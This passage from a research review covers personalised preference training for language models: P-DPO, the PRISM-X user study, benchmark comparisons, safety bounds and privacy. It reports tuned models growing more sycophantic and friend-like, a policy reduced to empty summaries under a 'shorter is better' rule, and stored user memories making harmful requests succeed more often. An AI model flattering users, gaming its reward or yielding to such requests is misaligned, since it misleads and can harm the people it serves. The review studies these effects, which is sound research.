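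P-RLHF can also add a written description of the user to the prompt. In PRISM-X, the model with user vectors received no such description.

### Training the policy directly

Like FSPO, P-RLHF usually trains the policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a fact about the second step of RLHF. The policy π with the highest penalised reward is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

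where π₀ is the original model, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Every policy therefore implies a reward. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can train the policy on preference pairs by putting its probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss.

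The personalised version, P-DPO, makes the policy depend on the user u as well as the prompt. The implied reward gap is

g(u) = β log[π(chosen|x,u)/π₀(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x,u)/π₀(rejected|x)],

and training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −α log σ(g(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(g(u₀)),

where u₀ is a generic user. Each preference pair counts twice, once with the vector of the person who made the choice and once with the generic vector. Both studies mostly set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. An unknown user receives the generic vector, which has learned from everybody's choices much as a pooled model would.

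Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a brief or a detailed answer and β is 0.5, the value in PRISM-X. For each of the sixty people who choose the brief answer 90% of the time, a perfectly trained P-DPO policy would favour that answer by 81 to 1. For each of the forty who choose it 10% of the time, the policy would favour the detailed answer by 81 to 1. For an unknown user, it would favour the brief answer by only 1.9 to 1.

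Li and colleagues also give a version for training a personalised reward model, where g(u) is the difference between the two responses' rewards for that user.

### Tests with simulated preferences

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on the Reddit summaries. They took the ten labellers with the most comparisons, about 2,300 each, and replaced their real choices with a rule that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter one. The table shows how often the trained policies' implied rewards ranked the two summaries correctly.

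| | Ordinary DPO | P-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer longer summaries | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Three who prefer shorter summaries | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| All ten | 58.9% | 91.0% |
| Unseen labellers | 55.4% | 55.3% |

P-DPO worked very well for seen users but made no difference for unseen users, as expected, since it gives them all the same vector. Setting α to 1, which removes the generic term, helped seen users slightly but made accuracy for unseen users fluctuate widely during training. A bank of five vectors did as well as separate offsets, but a bank of two reached only 73% on the ten seen labellers. Two vectors should be enough to represent two opposite tastes, so optimisation was probably the problem.

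For the three labellers who preferred shorter summaries, the policy learned to produce no text at all. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible one under the rule that shorter is better. A real person who keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary, but a policy can extrapolate that preference far beyond the comparisons it was inferred from, as it did here.

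The next test used six simulated users with simple demands, such as answers a child could understand or an unfriendly tone. GPT-4 made each user's choices in more than 8,000 comparisons and also judged the results. P-DPO beat ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. It also beat a model that had the user's demand in its prompt, but no preference training, 70% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained on PRISM's real choices, but asked GPT-4o to play the participants when judging the results. GPT-4o received each participant's survey answers, their feedback on the conversation and some of their other choices. Three versions of P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The sample was 76 prompts from 20 people, half of whom had not been seen in training and had no vector of their own. Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would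 each score 60% if a fifth of comparisons were ties.

### The participants return

For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of the original 1,500 participants in September 2025. They had been born in 52 countries. Each of them compared four models:

- the generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which already had its developer Meta's own preference training;
- the same model tuned with ordinary DPO on all PRISM participants' pooled preferences;
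- the same model tuned with P-DPO, using the participant's own user vector;
- a prompted model, which had no further training but received a description of the participant.

For the prompted model, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to the 8-billion or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. They also randomly assigned each participant either a description containing only demographic details or a fuller profile, which GPT-4o wrote from the participant's survey answers and earlier conversations.

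Each participant had four rounds of conversations. Three rounds repeated PRISM's themes, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In every round, the participant wrote an opening prompt, saw one response from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The models appeared under neutral names in random positions, so participants didn't know which was which.

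| | User vector | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to generic | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing. But pooled tuning alone accounts for three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and the user vector adds only 1.46 points. The same person's ratings varied by about 22 points between conversations, so most people would not notice a difference this small.

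Kirk and colleagues attribute most of the gain to training on feedback from a diverse population. The experiment shows that PRISM's feedback helped, but showing that its diversity helped would require a comparison with a model tuned on the same number of judgements from a more uniform group.

In head-to-head comparisons based on the full rankings, the model with user vectors beat the generic one 59% of the time, and the pooled model beat the generic one 58% of the time. Between the two tuned models, the one with user vectors won 51% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 53%. Without the pooled model, the 59% would have looked like good evidence for personalisation. The same caution applies to PReF, whose volunteers preferred personalised answers 67% of the time, because that study had no pooled model for comparison.

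### How secure is the 1.46-point gain?

The difference in ratings between the two tuned models is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, but this result depends on how one handles technical errors. Errors interrupted about 7% of conversations, usually because no processor was available, and they affected the pooled model more than the others. When a model failed to give its first response, participants rated it about 56 points lower. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these errors statistically and tried several other corrections.

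| Treatment of errors | Lead of user vectors over pooled tuning |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4.0 points |
| Statistical adjustment (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Leave out conversations with errors | 0.9 points |
| Leave out whole rounds with errors | 0.7 points |
| Leave out participants who met an error | 0.4 points |

The smaller leads are all within the margin of error. Another reason to prefer leaving out whole rounds is that when one model failed at the start, participants rated each of the others about 1.7 points higher, which would have most helped a model that rarely failed. The figures for first responses come only from rounds without errors, and the user vector still leads in these by 31.8% to 28.5%, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

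Even a secure lead would leave some doubt about whether personalisation caused it, because no participant tried the model with somebody else's vector. Training with the extra vectors and the double loss may have produced a slightly better chatbot for every user. Giving half the participants a stranger's vector would have shown whether the lead depended on users having their own.

Participants' impressions can't settle it either. Kirk and colleagues asked which first response felt most personalised, and in 79% of rounds people named the response they liked best. They also rated the pooled model, which had no information about them, as more likely to know their preferences than the prompted model, which had a description of them.

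*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a project at Delft University of Technology, found a similar result on PRISM's data with a different method, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. Separate adjustments for each user predicted preferences more accurately than a single adjustment for the whole population, but the difference was within sampling error on 197 records.

### Longer answers

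People often prefer longer responses, and preference tuning had made them longer. First responses averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49-character lead over the generic model would multiply the odds by about 1.25, close to the 1.31 that Kirk and colleagues measured for the pooled model.

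They then repeated the analysis with length held constant. The odds and ratings below are again relative to the generic model.

| | Pooled | User vector | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of favourite first response | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| … with length held constant | 1.02 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Odds of being ranked first | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| … with length held constant | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
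| Rating | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| … with length held constant | +2.54 | +3.26 | −1.96 |

Response length explains nearly all of the pooled model's advantage on first responses and about 40% of its advantage in ratings. After accounting for length, the model with user vectors still beats the generic model on all three measures, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that the vectors do more than lengthen responses. But after a full conversation, the two tuned models have the same odds of being ranked first, and the gap between their ratings shrinks to 0.7 points.

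Holding length constant may also be too strict. If someone wants a fuller explanation, the extra sentences are part of what makes the response better. A conversation can also run longer because the person likes the model.

The prompted model did poorly on first responses and rankings mostly because of length. Its lower ratings are also largely due to the larger version of Llama, which scored six points below the smaller one. If the two groups were about equal in size, adding a description to the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its rating by only about half a point. Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. Their result is more informative about token use, since the descriptions took between 17 and 58 times as many tokens as the ten learned vectors.

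### Flattery and friendliness

Kirk and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4, to score the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the two untuned models on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity and slightly lower on willingness to take a position.

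People gave higher ratings to responses with these traits. The table multiplies the change in each trait by that trait's association with the ratings, estimated in an analysis that included all the traits and length together.

| | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
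| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Together, these contributions make up about six points of the total difference of about seven between the tuned and untuned models. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for roughly a quarter of the total. These figures are correlational, so they are only a rough guide to what caused the higher ratings.

Personalisation isn't needed to produce this effect. The pooled model learned from the same feedback, and the increases are averages over both tuned models. The feedback favours agreeable answers, so any method that trains a policy to please the people who gave it is likely to make the policy more agreeable. A user vector could strengthen the effect for someone who particularly enjoys agreement, or weaken it for someone who dislikes it, but the averages can't show whether either happened.

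In conversations with the tuned models, sycophancy on one side also tended to be followed by slightly more on the other. When a person's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic on average. A reply that was one point more sycophantic predicted a 0.06-point increase in the person's next message. Such small effects would soon fade in a short conversation. Kirk and colleagues are more concerned about long-term use, and cite other research in which sycophantic AI reduced helpful behaviour towards other people and relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment. PRISM-X measured only what people thought within minutes of talking to a model.

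### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six sources of information that a chatbot could use to adapt to them. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Source | Useful | Comfortable | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user states | 77 | 77 | 74 |
| The user's ratings of responses | 74 | 75 | 70 |
| Chat history | 71 | 62 | 58 |
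| Demographic details | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Physiological responses | 41 | 32 | 34 |

Participants preferred methods that let them supply information deliberately. This favours reward models trained on explicit choices, even though answering questions takes effort. Using chat history requires no effort, and participants thought it nearly as useful as ratings, but they were much less comfortable with it. They had already agreed twice to rate chatbots for a research project, so they may be unusually comfortable with giving ratings.

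The participants' stated preferences had changed little in two years, although the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their views. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, but most edits were small. The share asking for personalised guidance did rise, from 42% to 50%.

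### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the users. They gave it each participant's demographic details, description of their values and statement about how an AI model should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same theme before ranking the models.

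Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with the real participant using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. As a benchmark, they compared each participant's ranking with the ranking implied by that participant's own ratings in the same round. The share of pairs in the same order, given in the table, is calculated from τ, with ties counted as half.

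| | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

Participants' rankings weren't perfectly consistent even within a few minutes, but GPT-4o was far worse at predicting those rankings than participants were at repeating them. Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening prompt before it held its own conversations made almost no difference.

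Yet the simulated users recovered the models' overall popularity almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. High correlations were easy to reach because there were only four models, both tuned ones were well ahead, and individual errors average out over 1,855 rounds. Much of the overall ranking also reflects tastes that most people share, such as a preference for longer and more specific answers. GPT-4o's judgements reflected the same tastes, so it could rank the models well without information about any particular person. When given the participants' conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the one with user vectors, reversing the one comparison that depends on individual preferences.

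Part of the problem was that GPT-4o's rankings depended on where each model appeared in the prompt. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time. People did so 24% and 29% of the time. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any model overall, but the bias still distorts individual rankings.

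The simulated conversations were also unlike real ones. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while some subjects came up only with people, including abortion, immigration to the UK and recent news. On the ten-point scales, simulated users scored 3.4 for sycophancy and 2.3 for naturalness, while people scored 1.2 and 7.3. Simulated users also often repeated phrases from their profiles. In response, the chatbots became more sycophantic, more specific and considerably more opinionated than they were with people, so a simulated user can mislead a developer about the chatbot as well as about the user.

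### What simulated users can establish

These results apply most directly to programs that simulate a particular person. In Li and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o simulated PRISM's participants, P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. It won 51% when the participants judged for themselves. The change of judge can't explain the whole difference, since the earlier test was small, counted ties as wins and gave the models written information about each user. But the earlier figures are clearly not a reliable estimate of what users would experience. The same doubt applies to PReF's results on PRISM, though GPT-4o's guesses there were about pairs of responses, not whole conversations.

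The PRISM-X results are less relevant to simulated users who follow a fixed rule, such as those in UltraFeedback-P or the labellers who always chose the longer summary. These users help test whether a method can find a strong preference when one exists. A method that fails this test, as VPL did with four types of user, is unlikely to do better with people. But passing doesn't show that people's preferences are strong and consistent enough to find. P-DPO gained 32 percentage points in accuracy for its ten rule-following labellers, but hardly anything for the PRISM-X participants.

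Kirk and colleagues tested a common but fairly simple simulation, and better ones may follow. But more information about the person doesn't always help much. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's earlier judgements and asked them to predict new ones. On average, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 48.0% for judgements of harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% for helpfulness, where guessing would give 33%. These averages include some poorly chosen set-ups, so the best set-ups did better.

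*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trains a simulator on a person's real messages, without a written profile. It needed about 1,000 messages from each of five people, far more than most users would give a developer testing a chatbot. Other tools have not yet been compared with real users. *PersonaEval* (2026), which simulates users of surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves calibration against human data to future work.

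Kirk and colleagues recommend that developers who use simulated users randomise the order of the models, start conversations from current news and match the way real people write. None of these steps would supply the missing information about what a given person prefers, so the people themselves have to judge at least some of the results.

### Known users, short answers and one small model

Every participant in PRISM-X was a seen user, whose earlier choices had shaped both the shared bank and their own weights. A new user would have received the generic vector. It should be possible to fit ten weights to a new user's first few choices while holding the bank fixed, but PRISM-X did not test this. The results therefore show what user vectors can do in favourable conditions, when the system already has data on each user.

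Another disadvantage was that PRISM contains only about six conversations per person, whereas Li and colleagues' labellers each supplied over 2,000 comparisons. User vectors might therefore achieve more with people who use a chatbot every day. Eldagla and colleagues' negative result on Community Alignment is a reason for caution, although P-DPO, unlike their method, trains the language model along with the user vectors.

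The training data also limited which preferences the vectors could learn. The responses came from models available in 2023 and were written under PRISM's 50-word limit, which Kirk and colleagues roughly kept for all four models in PRISM-X. Longer answers would leave more room for personal taste, such as a preference for worked examples or tables, so user vectors might help more without the limit.

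Kirk and colleagues tuned only one model, with 8 billion parameters. They suggest that participants may have returned to the subjects they discussed in 2023, which would have helped the pooled model because it can learn tastes indirectly from prompts. On this view, user vectors should help most when people with different tastes ask about the same things.

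## Methods compared on the same data: accuracy, minorities and safety

In February 2025, Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three datasets. One dataset was built so that people with opposite tastes ask the same things, which makes it the clearest test of user vectors if that is where they help most. They also checked how well each method serves people with unusual tastes and whether training on users' preferences makes a reward model less safe, both of which average accuracy can hide.

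### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues use "room for personalisation" to mean the most accuracy that any method could gain over a pooled model. It is the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by how consistently each person chooses. For the sixty people who like brief answers and the forty who like detailed ones, the pooled model is right 58% of the time and a model given each person's group would be right 90%, so the room for personalisation is 32 percentage points.

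Asking people the same question twice helps to find the limit on accuracy, which can be higher than the rate at which they repeat their answers. If everyone is equally consistent and c is the repeat rate, the best possible accuracy is (1 + √(2c − 1))/2. The people in the example repeat their answers 82% of the time, which gives a limit of 90%.

Jang and colleagues created the P-SOUPS dataset in 2023, with simulated users who have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. For PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues used eight existing reward models as the users. The third dataset, Reddit summaries (TL;DR), is limited to the five most prolific annotators.

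| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often the majority matches each user | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |
| Pooled model's accuracy | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Best method's lead over the pooled model | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

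The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the room for improvement is 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on PersonalLLM. Nobody measured how consistent the TL;DR annotators were, but Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent.

With a limit of 90%, TL;DR would also have 26 points of room, which seems far too much for a dataset whose annotators mostly agree. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time. (That figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match it 69% of the time.) Most of the 26 points is therefore error in predicting what most annotators prefer, which a better pooled model could remove.

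### Eight methods, three datasets

Dong and colleagues trained the reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The table shows accuracy for users seen in training when the models were trained on the largest training sets, which had between 35,000 and 100,000 samples.

| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
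| Pooled | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's identifier in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| User's three most relevant choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user vectors (from P-RLHF) | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The simplest approach, a separate model for each user, comes second on both simulated datasets, two to six points behind learned user vectors. On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods score within nine points of each other, and the existing reward model outperforms every method except user vectors.

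Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36 points between methods. The largest was on P-SOUPS, between a model given the user's identifier as text and one given a learned vector for the same identifier. The model given text did no better than guessing, so giving a model the user's identifier doesn't ensure that it learns to use it.

On P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% with 1,000 training samples and user vectors only 55%, but user vectors took the lead at 10,000. This is surprising, because sharing data between users should help most when data are scarce. A shared model may have to learn to tell users apart before it can learn from their contradictory choices. Separate models avoid this problem because each is trained on only one user's choices.

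VPL beat the pooled model by 13 points on P-SOUPS and matched it on the other two datasets. On PersonalLLM, its published accuracy is identical to the pooled model's for each of the eight users. Either posterior collapse or a copying error in the table could explain this.

### The user whom the majority gets wrong

Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one whose choices match the majority's less than half the time. PersonalLLM has one such user, user 8, whose choices match the majority's only 33% of the time.

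| | Average of the other seven users | User 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 77% | 35% |
| VPL | 77% | 35% |
| User's identifier in the prompt | 79% | 36% |
| Learned user vectors | 88% | 57% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 82% | 71% |
| GPO | 71% | 81% |

Replacing separate models with user vectors lowered user 8's accuracy by 14 points and raised the other seven users' by about six points on average. A developer who looked only at the overall average would choose user vectors and miss user 8's loss. GPO was the most accurate method for user 8, but its accuracy for two other users was 46% and 49%, no better than guessing.

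The pooled model's 35% accuracy for user 8 also means that reversing its predictions would be right about 65% of the time, more often than predictions from user vectors were. A single negative weight on a shared reward would be enough to reverse them, which PReF allows but LoRe does not.

### Thirty pairs from a new user

Dong and colleagues tested adaptation to new users on PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each.

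| Pairs from the new user | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar seen user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Separate model with the user's full data | 85% | 85% | 85% |

GPO, which trains on many users so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights, performed almost as well with 30 pairs as with full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs made it slightly worse. The table has no figures for VPL, although VPL was designed for new users.

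These users never contradict themselves, and GPO was already good at predicting the preferences of users it had trained on in this dataset. On P-SOUPS, it couldn't predict even its training users' preferences. Cai and colleagues found that GPO only matched the pooled model on PRISM and TL;DR, where the preferences come from real people.

### A benchmark with one question per person

*Personalized RewardBench*, published in April 2026, tests newer models on 2,830 questions, each from a different person. (The similarly named PersonalRewardBench is the older dataset introduced with SynthesizeMe.) Each question comes with criteria for what that person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them, and a reward model has to give the first a higher score.

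No model exceeded 76% in any of the three subject areas, and Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, with 72% on arts and 76% on both lifestyle and society. The models received no information about the person, so these scores show how accurate they can be using general good judgement alone. This works quite well because many personal criteria are also common sense, such as advising someone with a problem at work to talk to their supervisor. Human raters also found the rejected answers less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers, so some pairs differed in general quality as well as personal fit.

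When Gemini received the criteria, it chose correctly 98–99% of the time. The difference of more than 20 points shows how much accuracy depends on knowing what the person wants, but not how much of that can be inferred from the person's earlier questions. Adding those questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn them into a list of likely criteria recovered the loss and often produced a gain.

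The researchers had to change the personalised reward models substantially to test them on this benchmark, because it contains no earlier choices from any user. They trained the models on Chatbot Arena data and replaced the missing choices with a text profile of the user. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three subject areas, for two sizes of Llama 3.

| | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
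|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

With profiles, VPL ranks fourth of five on the smaller model and first on the larger one. The smaller pooled model with no profile has the best result in the table.

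### XRec, and the effect of swapping users

Some of the same researchers published another comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026). It used XRec, a set of tasks in which a language model explains why a product or place would suit a particular person. The model wrote 64 explanations for each case, and each method picked one. The ROUGE-L score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the chosen explanation's wording matches the person's own review.

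| | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Small ranking model without preference labels | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

GPO came first on all three platforms. VPL came second among the personalised reward models and was the best of the four that give each user their own vector. VPL was about level with Ma and colleagues' small ranking model, which uses the user's profile but needs no judgements from them.

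Ma and colleagues then ran the check that PRISM-X lacked, giving each user somebody else's fitted parameters or earlier choices. No trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. GPO's lead over VPL was several times larger than that, so the ranking mostly reflects how well each method picks a good explanation for users in general. The swap probably made so little difference because the language model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, which left the reward model little to personalise.

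### Why the rankings change

GPO's results show how unstable these comparisons are. It did no better than chance on P-SOUPS, adapted almost perfectly to new users on PersonalLLM, and ranked first on XRec. In Zhang and colleagues' test of P-GenRM on real Chatbot Arena visitors, GPO scored nine points below a pooled model.

How much users disagree explains part of this. On P-SOUPS, a method that can't distinguish between users scores about 50%, however good its language understanding is. On TL;DR, accuracy depends mostly on language understanding, and a method that detects real but small differences between users can easily lose more accuracy through weaker training than it gains from detecting them.

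The underlying language model matters just as much. VPL and GPO usually take fixed embeddings as input, so they can only use distinctions that those embeddings preserve. Changing the Llama model in *Personalized RewardBench* shifted VPL's score by ten points, more than the gap between most of the methods. The same change lowered the pooled model's score by seven points, so the two swapped places.

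Tests also differ in what a user supplies, which can be thousands of pairs, thirty pairs, eight earlier reviews or a paragraph of text. A method built for one kind of evidence may do badly on another. Baselines differ too. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* uses a pooled model trained on all the data outside the test users' target sets, which made it unusually hard to beat.

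Finally, the benchmarks define success differently. TL;DR uses people's choices, XRec uses overlap in wording, and the April benchmark uses written criteria. Other judges are a poor substitute for the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained to predict annotators' ratings of personalised answers correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, roughly the same as strong language models acting as judges. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately about what would suit someone else.

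A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark may not lead to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* used six general reward models to guide a small chatbot, and the least accurate one produced the second-best chatbot. The rank correlation between accuracy and the chatbot's quality was 0.26 when the reward model picked from 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the chatbot. These correlations were higher than for the older datasets, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance.

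### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether learning users' preferences weakens a reward model's existing abilities. They took a reward model that was good at recognising safe and well-reasoned responses, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and retested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark of response pairs with an agreed better answer. They report a loss of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax".

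| | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | PersonalLLM: safety | PersonalLLM: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| User's identifier in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 83% | 75% | 93% | 83% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% | 93% | 84% |

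The pooled model lost more than the separate models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, while the separate models lost 10 and 7. The losses therefore come from fine-tuning on these data, and personalising the model reduced them. Contradictory labels may be the cause, since a pooled model on P-SOUPS has almost nothing consistent to learn and can lose its earlier abilities during training. Dong and colleagues give no such figures for VPL, GPO or user vectors, and they didn't test a reward basis.

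None of the traits in P-SOUPS concerns safety, so these simulated users weren't asking for anything harmful. The reward model was forgetting what it had learned about safety, and a developer could probably limit that by keeping safety comparisons in the training data. That would not help with a user who prefers harmful responses, because an accurate personalised reward model will score those responses higher.

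### Bounds that a user cannot change

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that personalisation needs limits for this reason. They see benefits in it, since a few developers and crowdworkers otherwise decide which values a chatbot reflects. But they warn that it could reinforce people's biases, deepen polarisation and help people produce abuse at scale.

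One proposal limits personalisation in three tiers. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits, so one developer might allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right values and another might not. Users control whatever remains, such as style and reading level. A lower tier cannot override a higher one. The middle tier is the most contentious, because it leaves decisions about political content to companies that may be guided by profit.

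The proposal doesn't specify how to enforce the tiers in a reward model. Subtracting a penalty for harm, the obvious method, fails when a user's reward favours a harmful response by more than the penalty, for example by 3 points when the penalty is 2. VPL's rewards can also have very different scales for different users, so a penalty that is large enough for one user may hardly affect another's rankings. It is more reliable to have a shared safety model discard unacceptable responses and then rank the rest by the user's reward. Cai and colleagues suggest this filter as one option, though their own method enforces no safety constraints. The filter still depends on the safety model's accuracy.

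Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn the bound from users' choices. They split each user's reward for taking action a in state s into two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a),

where r_share is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Over L steps, personal tastes can favour one course of action over another by at most 2L times the largest personal reward. If K exceeds that, every user prefers every safe course to every unsafe one. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, K has to be more than 20.

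A pooled reward model would learn both this shared rule and the majority's goals. Lin and Brown therefore use VPL's encoder to learn a range of behaviours that different users like, all of which should be safe. For a new task, a second policy is trained only on the task's reward but can act only by choosing among those behaviours. In six simulated control tasks, this cut safety violations to about 3% of those by a policy trained without regard to safety, and kept 93% of the task reward earned by a method that was given the safety rule. In a very simple language test, harmful choices disappeared, but the task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

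The method assumes that all users agree about safety, and safety violations rose when Lin and Brown reversed some of the preference labels. It can transfer users' shared view of safety to new tasks, but it can't provide the top tier of Kirk and colleagues' scheme, which must apply even to users who reject it.

Some safety limits differ from user to user. *SafeCRS* (2026) describes a recommender system whose reward includes a penalty for suggesting anything that a particular user needs to avoid, and the penalty is larger for items nearer the top of the list. The system normalises each kind of reward separately before adding them up, so that the frequent safety and format rewards don't outweigh the rarer rewards for relevance.

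A bound on the reward also doesn't cover the effects of personal information that a chatbot reads directly. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested assistants that store memories of their users and found that even harmless memories made harmful requests more likely to succeed in most categories. Assistants that stored detailed episodes became less safe than those that kept more abstract memories. The experiment didn't involve personalised reward models, but it gives developers who put a user's history in the prompt a reason to use a short summary instead of a full record.

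## What a preference record reveals, and how it can be protected

Even a short summary of a user, or a vector of ten weights, is a record about a person. Every system that uses a personalised reward model has to keep such a record or ask the user the same questions at every visit.

### What each design keeps

| Design | Kept for each user | Where else the user leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL | Preference pairs, or a latent of up to 1,024 numbers | Encoder and reward model |
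| LoRe, PReF and reward features | A short list of weights | Reward basis |
| P-RLHF, as used in PRISM-X | An identifier and ten weights | Shared bank, generic vector and language model |
| GPO | Preference pairs | The added transformer |
| PLUS | A written summary | Summariser and reward model |
| SynthesizeMe | A written persona and example pairs | Any reward model trained on the prompts |
| P-GenRM | Earlier choices | Prototypes, and evaluations for similar users |

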